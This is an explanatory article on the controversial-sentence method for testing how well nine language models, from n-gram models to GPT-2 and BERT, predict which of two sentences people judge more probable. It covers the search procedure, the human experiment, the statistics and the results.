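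Each chosen triplet provided three comparisons for people to judge: the original against each synthetic sentence, and the two synthetic sentences against each other. This made 30 comparisons for each pair of models and 1,080 in all.

Comparisons with an original sentence need more careful interpretation, because the accepting model may score the two sentences almost equally. For example, BERT was the accepting model when the program changed "There were no guns in the Bronze Age" to "There is rich finds from the Bronze Age".

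| Sentence | BERT (accepting) | ELECTRA (rejecting) |
|---|---|---|
| There were no guns in the Bronze Age. | −48.48 | −30.40 |
| There is rich finds from the Bronze Age. | −48.46 | −44.34 |

BERT's probability hardly changed when the sentence became ungrammatical, which is a failure if people clearly prefer the original. The ungrammatical sentence's figure is not meaningfully better, because the two differ by only 0.02 and another set of random word orders could probably reverse that. When the two synthetic sentences are compared with each other, the difference is usually far too large under both models to be due to chance in the calculation.

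### Probabilities from models that use context on both sides

Four of the nine models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and ELECTRA, are bidirectional. They learned to use the words on both sides of a gap, so they have no natural starting point for calculating the probability of a whole sentence. Golan and colleagues therefore started with eight blanks, filled in the sentence's words in 100 random orders, and averaged the total log probabilities.

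If the probabilities were consistent, a single order of filling in the words would be enough. The probability of "salt" times the probability of "sand" given "salt" would equal the probability of "sand" times the probability of "salt" given "sand". Bidirectional models don't necessarily follow this rule, because their separate predictions don't have to be consistent with each other, so filling in a sentence from left to right can give a different total from filling it in from right to left. An eight-word sentence has 40,320 possible orders. The researchers sampled 100 because the totals stayed close to their average.

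A similar problem occurs within words. One model may store "beehive" as a single token, while another splits it into "bee" and "hive". For a split word, the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the pieces:

log p(beehive) = ½ [log p(bee | blank) + log p(hive | bee)] + ½ [log p(hive | blank) + log p(bee | hive)]

Suppose a model splits "beehive" into "bee" and "hive" (the figures here are invented). With "hive" blank, it gives "bee" a log probability of −9. With "bee" filled in, it gives "hive" −2, for a total of −11. In the other order, it gives "hive" −10 and then "bee" −0.5, for a total of −10.5. The estimate for the word is the average of the two totals, −10.75. At each step, the researchers also excluded tokens that would have changed the number of words and rescaled the remaining probabilities, so that every model scored sentences of exactly eight words.

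A popular alternative, the pseudo-log-likelihood, is quicker to calculate. It hides one token at a time, leaves all the others visible, and adds up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. With the same invented figures, "beehive" would get −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, because each half is easy to guess when the other half is visible. The score leaves out how surprising the whole word is in the sentence, so a long, rare word that splits into many tokens can look very probable.

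The researchers tested the two methods with controversial sentences. They made two copies of BERT, one for each method, and searched for sentence pairs on which the copies disagreed. They did the same for RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which gave 40 pairs for each model, and showed all 120 pairs to 30 people. One pair for BERT was the following:

| Sentence | Pseudo-log-likelihood | Average over orders | People who chose it |
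|---|---|---|---|
| I found so many in things and called. | −55.14 | −55.89 | 30 |
| Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone. | −22.84 | −162.31 | 0 |

This is one of the worst failures of the pseudo-log-likelihood, but across all the pairs, the average over orders also matched people's judgments considerably better than the pseudo-log-likelihood did, for each of the three models. On randomly chosen Reddit sentences, the pseudo-log-likelihood had been slightly more accurate.

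A search for disagreement will favor sentences where a flaw in the probability calculation makes the models appear to disagree, so anyone applying the method to other models should check that calculation first. The average over orders passed this test against one alternative calculation, but it may still have flaws.

### Making the search affordable

The program can choose from up to 29,157 words at each position. The four simplest models are fast enough for it to calculate the probability of every possible replacement sentence. These are the 2-gram model, a 3-gram model that uses the two preceding words, and two recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word.

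GPT-2 is slower, so the program first checked each word's log probability given the words before it. It tried a word only if this was at least −10, a probability of about one in 22,000. If fewer than ten words qualified, it lowered the threshold in steps of 5 until at least ten did. This saved time but may have excluded some words that would have reduced GPT-2's probability for the sentence the most.

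Scoring one sentence with a bidirectional model takes at least 800 predictions, because the calculation uses 100 orders of eight steps each. Testing every word in the vocabulary at one position would take more than 23 million. The researchers avoided most of this work by estimating the sentence's probability from a number that takes far fewer predictions to compute. If the program blanks out one word and leaves the other seven in place, a single prediction gives the probability of every word in the vocabulary for that gap. A word that fits the gap well usually gives the whole sentence a higher probability too, though not always.

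To use this relationship, the program calculated the full sentence probability for the words that fitted the gap best and worst, and added the figure it already had for the current word. It fitted a straight line to these three points and used it to predict the sentence probability for every other word. It then calculated the actual sentence probability for the most promising candidate. If the candidate lowered the rejecting model's probability, the program accepted it and moved to another position. If not, the program added the new point, fitted the line again and tried the next candidate. It gave up after five failures.

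With this shortcut, the rejecting model evaluates at most seven new sentences at each position instead of 29,157. The search is less thorough, however, because the program accepts the first improvement for a bidirectional model instead of finding the best replacement, as it does for the simple models. It may therefore miss strong disagreements between two bidirectional models, so a low controversiality score for such a pair is weak evidence that the models agree.

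Even so, the full set required a computing cluster. According to the code's documentation, each synthetic sentence takes a few minutes to generate, depending on the models, and two graphics processors per machine are recommended. With 100 triplets for each of 36 model pairs, the researchers needed 7,200 synthetic sentences. At three minutes each, a single machine would take 15 days.

### The idea came from research on image quality

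Golan and colleagues compare their search to the maximum differentiation competition. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, illustrate the competition with a bright square on a darker background. Two models predict how strong the contrast will look. The first uses the difference in brightness between the square and the background, and the second divides this difference by the brightness of the background.

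Suppose brightness can range from 1 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 10 and a square of 20. The procedure holds one model's prediction fixed while it pushes the other to its highest and lowest values, and then reverses the roles. This produces four images:

| Held fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Difference ÷ background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
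| Difference | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Ratio | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first model predicts that the first two images have equal contrast. If people can easily tell which has the stronger contrast, that model is wrong. The last two images test the second model in the same way. A model is better if people find its "equal" images harder to tell apart, but both models can fail.

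Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of how badly an image is distorted. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of the distorted image and the original. The structural similarity index compares brightness patterns in small patches of the two images. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images. When the distortion was slight, they could only guess. At medium and high levels, they could distinguish images with the same mean squared error much more easily than images with the same structural similarity, so structural similarity was the better model.

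The sentence search also reverses the roles, but it uses a different condition. An image program can hold a model's rating exactly constant by adjusting thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. A sentence program can only exchange whole words, so it will rarely find a second sentence with exactly the same probability. Golan and colleagues therefore required the accepting model's probability to stay the same or rise.

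The two programs also search differently. Wang and Simoncelli used gradients, which show how a model's rating responds to a small change in each pixel, so their method needs models whose gradients can be calculated. The word-by-word search needs only the models' probabilities. Gradients can also be useful for text, and Srikant, Tuckute and colleagues developed GOLI, which uses them to transform a random sentence into one that meets an experimenter's goal.

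Some weaknesses that Wang and Simoncelli list also apply to sentences. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, and the stimuli can be highly unnatural. A model that passes the test may still be wrong, because the test can only provide evidence against a model.

### Scoring five models at once

The search by Golan and colleagues handles two models at a time, so nine models require 36 searches. The MIT thesis *Synthesizing controversial sentences for testing the brain-predictivity of language models* instead scored the disagreement among five models together: GPT-2, XLM, T5, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

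At each point in a sentence, every model gives a probability to each word that could come next. The thesis measured how far these predictions differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With equal weights for the models, it is

divergence = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If all five models make the same prediction, averaging changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If each model gives a different word a probability of 1, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but the averaged prediction gives each of the five words a probability of one fifth. The divergence is then at its maximum, the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61. The divergence equals the expected information gain from one answer when all the models are considered equally likely to be right.

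The thesis's program picks a random position in the sentence and generates candidate sentences by replacing the word there, deleting it or inserting another one. It samples one of them and keeps it if the disagreement score rises. It stops when the score hasn't changed for a set number of rounds, such as 1,000.

The program raised the score, but the sentences became incoherent. When it drew new words at random from the 10,000 most common, a remark about someone being nicer in private turned into "children affairs also Harry swell ahead when family are civil expression were". When BERT suggested words to fit the context, it often suggested words like "the" and "and". A sentence about an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities lost both "Iran" and "Russia" and ended with "fighting the an". Words that fit well may also reduce disagreement, according to the thesis, because the other models would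 assign them high probability too. In the later study, the condition on the accepting model helped limit this loss of coherence, because at least one model had to rate the new sentence as probable as one written by a person.

A high divergence is also harder to test on people. It shows that the models expect different next words, but it doesn't give two sentences that the models rank in opposite orders, so there is no simple question to ask people. The plan in the thesis was to record readers' brain activity instead and compare it with each model's predictions. But the divergence score was a poor guide to how far those predictions differed, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in a check on new sentences. The thesis ended before any test on people.

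### What the search needs from a model

Selecting sentences from a collection and rewriting them both require the model's probability for a sentence the researcher supplies, even one the model would never produce itself. Selection needs one probability per sentence. Rewriting needs many more because each word choice depends on the previous one, and the shortcuts for rewriting also require the model's probabilities for a large part of the vocabulary at a single position.

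Anyone who can download and run a model can obtain all of these probabilities. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text and hides most or all of the probabilities. If an interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely next words, and "grappling" was not among them after "experience with", the sum for the sentence would be incomplete.

Researchers can instead ask such a model which of two sentences is more probable. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared answers to questions of this kind with probabilities read directly from the models. The answers were generally a poorer measure of what a model had learned about language, and they became less consistent with the probabilities as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a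 wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and they consider the loss of access to probabilities a drawback of closed interfaces.

A researcher could still collect sentence pairs on which two closed models give opposite answers and ask people which answer is right. But the errors would be in the models' stated judgments and could not be attributed to their underlying probabilities. The rewriting search would also be harder, because a choice between two sentences doesn't show how strongly a model prefers one. The program could not tell which of thousands of replacement words lowers the probability the most.

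## How do people settle the dispute, and how are the models scored?

Golan and colleagues assembled 1,440 controversial sentence pairs. They selected 360 of these from Reddit, and the other 1,080 each contained at least one synthetic sentence. They added 90 random pairs of Reddit sentences for comparison, then asked people to choose the more probable sentence in every pair.

### What each participant did

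The researchers found their 100 participants through Prolific, an online platform. Each of the ten groups had its own set of sentences, and each participant judged 165 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Pairs per participant |
|---|---|
| Two natural sentences, selected to be controversial | 36 |
| A natural sentence and a synthetic version of it | 72 |
| Two synthetic versions of the same natural sentence | 36 |
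| Two random natural sentences | 9 |
| A natural sentence and the same words in random order | 12 |

Every group judged one example for each of the 36 pairs of models. The three comparisons from a triplet went to different groups, so nobody saw the same sentence twice. Each participant saw the sentence pairs in a different random order. The left and right positions were also shuffled, so a habit of choosing the left-hand sentence could not favour a model.

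Each sentence had three buttons under it, labelled "somewhat confident", "confident" and "very confident", so one click recorded both a choice and a degree of confidence. The instructions warned that some sentences would sound strange and gave an estimated time of 25 to 35 minutes for the task, or roughly 9 to 13 seconds per pair.

The 12 scrambled sentences checked whether participants were paying attention. The researchers rejected the data of 21 people who picked the unscrambled sentence fewer than 11 times, and replaced them with 21 others who passed. Someone clicking at random would pass about once in 315 attempts. Random answers agree with every model about half the time, so keeping them would have pulled all the models' scores towards 50% and made the models harder to tell apart.

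### Why people chose between sentences instead of rating them

In the earlier image study, people judged one picture at a time. This works for asking which digit a picture shows, but few people have a fixed scale for how probable a sentence is. A clumsy sentence may seem fine after five strings of nonsense but poor after five ordinary remarks. Golan and colleagues showed each sentence on the same screen as another one for comparison, to reduce this influence of earlier trials.

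People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's averaged 3.65. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. When the annotators compared two items at a time, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people agreed with one another more when they compared image captions than when they rated them directly.

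A forced choice can also detect a difference with fewer people. *Judgment Data*, a guide for linguists by Schütze and Sprouse, describes an analysis of 48 contrasts between sentence types from a syntax textbook. For 95% of them, a forced choice had at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 11 participants, each giving one judgment per sentence type. Magnitude estimation, in which people rate a sentence as a multiple of a reference sentence, needed 35 participants to do as well.

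But these figures come from a somewhat different task. Linguists usually ask participants to judge only whether a native speaker could say a sentence, not how likely anyone is to say it, whereas Golan and colleagues asked about likelihood. The advantage of a forced choice probably carries over, but the exact sample sizes may not.

A forced choice also has drawbacks. Schütze and Sprouse point out that it gives only indirect information about the size of a difference and none about where either sentence falls on the overall scale. Picking the less terrible of two bad sentences produces the same answer as picking the better of two good ones. The confidence buttons give some information about size, but they can't show whether both sentences were bad.

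### How often people agreed

The study counted the pairs on which at least nine of the ten people chose the same sentence.

| Kind of pair | At least nine of ten agreed |
|---|---|
| Random natural sentences | 52.2% |
| Controversial natural sentences | 36.6% |
| Natural and synthetic | 67.6% |
| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% |

All four figures are far above chance. Golan and colleagues give the chance rate as 1.1%, the probability that at least nine people choosing at random pick one particular sentence. Agreement on either sentence would count, so the chance rate should be about twice that, 2.1%, though this makes no practical difference here.

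People agreed least often on the controversial natural pairs. A likely reason is that at least one model had to rank each sentence at or above the median, which would exclude many obviously odd sentences. A random pair can easily combine an ordinary remark with an odd one. Synthetic sentences often contain a plain error, which makes the choice easier.

A vote of 10 to 0 or 9 to 1 shows clearly which model is wrong, but a vote of 6 to 4 doesn't, because ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about three times in four. On nearly two-thirds of the controversial natural pairs, at least two people disagreed with the majority. However, the study scores the models on individual choices, so it doesn't need a verdict on each pair.

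### Accuracy and the noise ceiling

To calculate accuracy, the researchers ignored the size of the difference between the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences, as well as how confident the participants were. A model scores a point each time a participant chooses the sentence to which the model assigned a higher probability, and its accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of choices. On the pair about rust and Vernon Roche, ELECTRA scored ten points out of ten and GPT-2 scored none.

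If people split 7 to 3, no model can score more than 70% on that pair, because it must pick one of the two sentences. A score of 70% over a whole experiment might therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how much people agree. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach, and the study gives lower and upper bounds for it.

For the lower bound, the researchers predicted each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine people in the group. For the upper bound, they included the person's own vote in the majority. With ten people per group, the two calculations work out as follows:

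| Vote | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 to 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 to 5 | 0% | 50% |

When ten people vote 7 to 3, the other nine favor the choice of each person in the majority by 6 to 3, so they predict it correctly. For each of the three in the minority, the other nine favor the opposite sentence by 7 to 2, so the prediction is wrong. The bounds differ only when the vote is tied. In a 5 to 5 tie, leaving out one person gives a 5 to 4 majority for the sentence that person rejected, so the prediction is wrong for all ten. A model that picked either sentence would be right for five of them.

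The lower bound is therefore a cautious standard. Nine people are also a small sample, so their majority won't always match the preference of English speakers in general, which an ideal model would predict. A model that scores clearly below the lower bound is failing to predict preferences that people share, but one that reaches it may still make mistakes, particularly if the test contains few difficult pairs. The upper bound has the opposite bias because it uses the answers it has to predict, and no model could beat it on the same data.

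### Could the differences be due to chance?

The study's 100 participants don't provide 100 independent tests of a model, because the ten people in each group saw the same sentences. If a group's set happened to include several sentences that GPT-2 handles badly, all ten people's results would count against GPT-2. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain more generally, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, that a test based only on the variation between people can't support conclusions about new stimuli.

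Golan and colleagues treated each group as one replication of the experiment. Both the people and the sentences changed from group to group, so a difference that recurs across groups should hold for other people and for other sentences of the same kind. This gave every model ten accuracy scores. The researchers compared models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like this:

1. In each group, subtract model B's accuracy from model A's.
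2. Rank the ten differences from smallest to largest, ignoring the sign.
3. Add up the ranks of the groups in which B did better, and do the same for A.
4. Calculate how often a result at least this uneven would occur if each group were equally likely to favour either model. This is the p-value.

If A does better in all ten groups, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. If B wins only the group with the smallest difference, it is 0.004. If B wins only the group with the largest difference, it rises to 0.084, which researchers would not usually call significant. Comparing the models within each group also keeps an unusually easy set of sentences from making one model look better.

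Comparing every pair of nine models takes 36 tests, and about two would reach the usual 5% level by chance if all the models were equally good. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It sorts the 36 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. The first threshold is 0.0014, which is lower than any p-value that ten groups can produce. A single difference between two models could therefore never be significant on its own, however large, but two differences with p-values of 0.002 would both pass. The study used the same test to compare each model with the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

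### Taking confidence into account

Accuracy doesn't reflect how strong each preference is, so Golan and colleagues also calculated the signed-rank cosine similarity between each participant's ratings and each model's log probability ratios. Each ratio is the log probability of the second sentence minus that of the first, so a positive value means the model gave the second sentence a higher probability.

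Suppose a participant judges three pairs of sentences, and we number the three levels of confidence 1, 2 and 3. (The study used 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which gives the same ranks.) The participant is very confident in the second sentence of the first pair, somewhat confident in the second sentence of the second pair, and confident in the first sentence of the third pair.

| Pair | Human rating | Human signed rank | Model's log ratio | Model's signed rank | Product |
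|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +10 | +3 | 9 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −2 | 4 |

To get the signed ranks, one ranks the numbers by size, ignoring their signs, and then puts the signs back. The model's −2 is the smallest of its three numbers, so its signed rank is −1. The similarity is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared ranks:

(9 − 1 + 4) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 12/14 ≈ 0.86

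The similarity can range from −1 to 1. The model disagrees with the participant about the second pair, but this lowers the similarity only slightly because both preferences are weak. If the model's log ratios were −10, +2 and −5, it would disagree about the first pair instead, and the similarity would be (−9 + 1 + 4)/14, or about −0.29. The model's accuracy is two out of three in both cases.

An ordinary correlation would be unsuitable because it depends on which sentence of a pair comes first. Swapping the two sentences reverses both the human sign and the model's sign, which should not affect the score. But swapping the sentences of the third pair raises the ordinary correlation between the signed ranks from 0.90 to 0.96. The cosine similarity stays at 12/14 because reversing both signs leaves their product unchanged.

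With only three levels of confidence and many pairs, most of a participant's ratings are tied. The study gives tied ratings their average rank, which can keep even a perfect model below 1. For example, a participant who is equally confident about three pairs might have signed ranks of +2, +2 and −2. A model with signed ranks of +3, +1 and −2 would prefer the same sentence as the participant in every pair but score only (6 + 2 + 4)/14, or 0.86. This score therefore needs its own noise ceiling. The researchers calculated the ceiling's lower bound by replacing the model's predictions with the average signed ranks of the other nine participants.

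Using ranks avoids having to decide how likely a person is to choose one sentence over the other when the log ratio is 18 or 20. But the method assumes that people feel more confident when the difference in probability is larger. A participant might instead be very confident about a small difference because one sentence contains an obvious spelling or grammar mistake.

### Two opponents' scores add up to 100%

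On a controversial pair, every choice a participant makes agrees with exactly one of the two targeted models. The two models' accuracies over all the pairs made for them therefore add up to 100%.

Such a score can be misleading on its own, as one of the study's results shows. The researchers changed Reddit sentences so that their probability fell under the 2-gram model but not under GPT-2. People preferred the changed sentence in only 22 of 100 choices, so GPT-2's accuracy was 22% and the 2-gram model's was 78%, although GPT-2 is much better overall. GPT-2 scored low because the search had made it the model that accepts the changed sentence, and people usually preferred the original. Golan and colleagues report results for the accepting and rejecting roles separately to make this effect visible.

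By the same arithmetic, the nine models' accuracies must average exactly 50%. Each was a targeted model for 80 of the 360 controversial natural pairs, ten against each opponent, and every choice gives a point to one of the pair's two targeted models. The average would still be 50% with nine far better models. The noise ceiling is above 50% whenever people mostly agree, so some models must fall below it, and the experiment shows which ones do and by how much.

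A model's score also depends on its opponents. If a model averages 60% against eight opponents and scores 90% against a newly added ninth, its average rises to 63.3% even though the model hasn't changed.

The gap between two models' accuracies is much wider on pairs they disagree about than on ordinary pairs, and accuracy on controversial pairs does not measure how often a model errs on ordinary text. GPT-2 and RoBERTa preferred the same sentence in 84 of the 90 random pairs. Ten people judged each pair, so only the 60 choices on the other six pairs, out of 900 in total, could favour one model over the other. If GPT-2 matched 40 of those 60, it would score 67% on the six disputed pairs and RoBERTa 33%, a gap of 33 percentage points. Over all 900 choices, GPT-2 would match 20 more than RoBERTa, a gap of only 2.2 points.

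When there are more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong, so their scores need not add up to 100%. In the image competition described in *I Am Going MAD*, both classifiers could also be right, for instance if one labeled an image as guacamole and the other labeled it as the mortar holding the guacamole, so the two accuracies could add up to more than 100%. The competition ranked its classifiers using the ratio of the two accuracies.

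Correct labels for the cases where two models disagree are enough to show which model is more accurate, but they may not be enough to rank the models on other scores. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of F1, a common score for classifiers that look for "positive" cases, such as diabetes in health records. F1 is twice the number of real positives the classifier finds, divided by the sum of all real positives and all cases it labels positive.

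In one example, classifier Q labels three items positive that classifier C labels negative, and only one of the three is positive. The classifiers agree on seven other items, labelling three positive and four negative. Three more real positives are somewhere among those seven.

| Where the other three positives are | Q's correct answers | C's correct answers | Q's F1 | C's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
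| Among the items both labelled negative | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the items both labelled positive | 8 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The disagreements alone show that C has one more correct answer in both cases. But Q has the higher F1 in the first case and C in the second, so comparing their F1 scores also requires labels for some of the items on which they agree. Signed-rank similarity has the same problem. Two models can prefer the same sentence with different strengths, so pairs on which they agree can still affect which model scores higher.

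### Why targeted trials and all trials need separate scores

Golan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy on controversial pairs using only the pairs made to target that model. They calculated the signed-rank similarity using all the pairs, including those made for other models.

Each participant judged 144 controversial pairs, and any one model was a target in 32 of them. The search selected those 32 because the model disagreed with an opponent about them. It selected each of the other 112 because two other models disagreed, regardless of what this one would predict, so the model may well do better on those. If it matched people on 50% of its targeted pairs and 80% of the rest, its accuracy on all 144 would be 73%. Comparing that 73% with another model's 50% on targeted pairs would suggest a large difference between two models that might be equally good.

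The score on all trials compares every model on the same sentences, and its larger amount of data makes small differences easier to detect. The score on targeted trials can compare models on mostly different sentences. For example, GPT-2 and ELECTRA were each targets for 80 controversial natural pairs but shared only ten. The targeted score is the harder test because the search looked for each model's weaknesses.

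If someone reuses the published sentences to test a newer model, none of the pairs target that model, so all of them resemble the 112 pairs in the example. A high score would show that the model avoids many of the older models' mistakes, but finding its own mistakes would require a new search that pairs it with a suitable second model.

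## What did the test of nine language models find?

GPT-2 predicted people's choices best, but the researchers found sentences on which each of the nine models was clearly wrong. The models were statistically indistinguishable on random pairs of sentences from Reddit, but their accuracies ranged from 18% to 77% on pairs of synthetic sentences.

### The nine models

The 2-gram and 3-gram models are tables of counts. To estimate how probable "sand" is after "and", the 2-gram model divides the number of times "and sand" occurs in its training text by the number of times "and" occurs. The 3-gram model does the same with the two preceding words. Both adjust their counts so that a sequence missing from the training text doesn't get a probability of zero.

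Two of the models are recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the words so far. One is a simple recurrent neural network (RNN). The other is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which can more easily keep information over many words.

The remaining five are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. BERT learned to fill in hidden words and predict which sentence comes next. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers dropped the sentence task and trained it for longer on more text. XLM shares that architecture, and its training included translated text. ELECTRA learned to detect replaced words.

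Golan and colleagues trained the four simpler models on text from Reddit, Wikipedia, old books and local news, and used ready-made versions of the five transformers. All nine models are old by the standards of 2026, and the idea of an n-gram model goes back to 1948.

### Random pairs could not separate them

All nine models did better than chance on the 90 random pairs. No two differed significantly, and none fell significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling, the estimate of how well a perfect model would do. These pairs alone therefore provided no statistical evidence that any model, even the 2-gram model, departed from human judgment.

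The main reason is that the models mostly agreed. Even GPT-2 and the RNN, which agreed least, ranked 68 of the 90 pairs the same way, leaving only 22 pairs on which one could do better than the other.

The 2-gram model's success also shows that random sentence pairs are an easy test. The model cannot connect a verb to a subject three words earlier or detect that a sentence makes no sense as a whole. But when one sentence contains more familiar word sequences than the other, counting those sequences is often enough to predict which sentence people will choose.

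### Controversial pairs produced a ranking

Golan and colleagues published the results for each of the 36 pairings of models. Averaging each model's results against its eight opponents gives the following accuracies, each based on 800 human choices:

| Model | Two natural sentences | Two synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 73% | 77% |
| RoBERTa | 69% | 75% |
| ELECTRA | 61% | 77% |
| LSTM | 57% | 42% |
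| BERT | 43% | 64% |
| 3-gram | 41% | 32% |
| XLM | 37% | 44% |
| RNN | 36% | 22% |
| 2-gram | 33% | 18% |

On natural sentences, GPT-2 was significantly better than every model except RoBERTa. On the pairs used to compare those two, people sided with GPT-2 in 51 of 100 choices. The six models ranked below ELECTRA fell significantly short of the noise ceiling. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA did not, although each still failed badly on some pairs.

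One of BERT's worst failures involved two ordinary Reddit sentences, "Grow up and quit whining about minor inconveniences" and "The extra a is the correct Sanskrit pronunciation". BERT gave the first a log probability of −82.74 and the second −51.06, so it rated the second as far more likely. GPT-2 gave them −35.66 and −51.10, rating the first as more likely, and all ten people did the same.

With synthetic sentences, the gap between the best and worst models' average accuracy grew from 40 percentage points to 59. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were each significantly more accurate than the other six models. Every model except GPT-2 was significantly below the noise ceiling.

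The order in the middle of the table depends on the kind of sentence. In tests of BERT against the LSTM, people sided with the LSTM in 70 of 100 choices with natural sentences, but with BERT in 73 of 100 with synthetic sentences. Each result comes from only ten sentence pairs, but the two models' averages against all opponents shifted in the same direction. This may be because many synthetic sentences contain plain errors, which BERT may detect better than the LSTM, while a choice between two real Reddit comments depends more on how common their subjects and phrasing are.

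### What the worst errors looked like

GPT-2's worst failure on a pair of synthetic sentences came in its comparison with RoBERTa. All ten people chose "You can reach his stories on an instant" over "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope". GPT-2 gave the antelope sentence a log probability 24.47 higher, which makes it about 40 billion times as probable if the logarithms are natural. Neither sentence is good English, but the first is understandable and has only one wrong preposition, while the second becomes incoherent after "behead a". GPT-2 was the best model in the study, but its 77% accuracy on such pairs doesn't show how severe its individual failures can be.

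Some of the weaker models assigned higher probability to sentences whose parts look reasonable but don't fit together. The LSTM rated "West Surrey refused to form the White House" as more probable than "President Trump threatens to storm the White House". The RNN rated "Roughly lanes being alive in a statement ratings" as more probable than "Las beans taste best with a mustard sauce", by more than 82 in log probability. All ten people chose the other sentence in both cases.

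Golan and colleagues also looked for simple properties of the synthetic sentences that might explain the errors. Compared with people, the RNN and the two n-gram models favoured sentences with rarer words, while ELECTRA and XLM favoured sentences with more common ones. GPT-2, the LSTM, the RNN and the n-gram models favoured sentences whose words were less related in meaning, while ELECTRA favoured sentences whose words were more related.

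These tendencies suggest possible causes of the errors but don't establish them. The search chose each sentence for the difference between two models, so a tendency that seems to belong to one model may come from the models it was compared with. For example, if RoBERTa assigned very low probabilities to sentences with unrelated words, the pairs would tend to show GPT-2 favoring such sentences even if unrelated words had no effect on GPT-2's probabilities.

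### Every model accepted sentences that people rejected

In the hardest test for the models, people chose between a sentence from Reddit and an altered version that one model, the "accepting model", rated at least as probable. If that model's ratings matched people's judgments, people would choose the altered sentence at least half the time.

People preferred the original instead. All nine models scored below 50% on the pairs in which they had accepted the altered sentence, and all nine were significantly below the noise ceiling. These are each model's worst failures among four of the stronger models:

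| Model | Original sentence | Altered sentence | Original's log probability | Altered sentence's log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | I always cover for him and make excuses. | We either wish for it or ourselves do. | −36.46 | −36.15 |
| RoBERTa | This is why I will never understand boys. | This is why I will never kiss boys. | −46.88 | −46.75 |
| ELECTRA | One of the ones I did required it. | Many of the years I did done so. | −35.97 | −35.77 |
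| XLM | You did a great job on cleaning them. | She did a great job at do me. | −40.38 | −39.89 |

All ten people chose the original every time. The models preferred the altered sentences only slightly, but these are still errors, because a model that rates two sentences almost equally is predicting that people will be divided.

GPT-2 and RoBERTa also make different kinds of errors. GPT-2's altered sentence is nearly meaningless, while RoBERTa's is grammatical and differs from the original by one word. People presumably found RoBERTa's sentence a less common thing to say than the original. A model would therefore need more than grammar to agree with people on this task.

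The researchers found GPT-2's error in the table by using a weaker model, the 2-gram model, to reject the altered sentence. The 2-gram model's log probability fell from −106.95 for the original sentence to −122.28 for the altered one, so its preference, based on word counts, matched people's judgment in this case, unlike GPT-2's. This doesn't show that the 2-gram model is generally good at assessing English sentences, because replacing words in a sentence that somebody wrote usually makes it worse.

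For the same reason, the models looked much better on the pairs in which they had rejected the altered sentence. None scored significantly below the noise ceiling on those pairs.

Occasionally, altering a sentence improved it. The program changed "Sit at the front and break your neck" to "Stand near the cafe and sip your coffee", and all ten people preferred the new version. ELECTRA rated it slightly higher than the original, while the RNN rated it much lower.

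When Golan and colleagues combined all the types of sentence pairs and took people's confidence into account, GPT-2 came first, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT. XLM and the LSTM came next, ahead of the RNN and the two n-gram models. Every model was significantly below the noise ceiling. GPT-2 had not been significantly below it on the pairs of two natural or two synthetic sentences, but the combined score used more data and included the altered sentences that GPT-2 had wrongly accepted.

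### Did the calculation favour GPT-2?

If the average over orders were a poor estimate of sentence probability, the four bidirectional models might do worse than GPT-2 because of the calculation. In a follow-up experiment with 120 controversial pairs and 30 people, this average agreed with people better than the pseudo-log-likelihood did. That supports using the average, but doesn't show that it is as good as GPT-2's simple sum. The follow-up also left out XLM. Unlike the main experiment, it used the same 120 pairs for every participant and tested significance only across people, so it is weaker evidence that the result would hold for new sentences.

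Differences in how the models divide words into tokens could also have affected the ranking. In 40 synthetic pairs that set GPT-2 against other transformers, GPT-2 preferred the sentence with more tokens 24 times and the one with fewer 3 times. BERT had the opposite tendency, preferring fewer tokens 28 times and more tokens 4 times. But when Golan and colleagues corrected the models' predictions for the number of tokens, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average and the ranking stayed the same.

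### Why the ranking doesn't explain itself

Unlike the main experiment, the comparison of the two calculations changed only one factor. Both models in each pair were the same network with the same training, so any difference between them had to come from the calculation.

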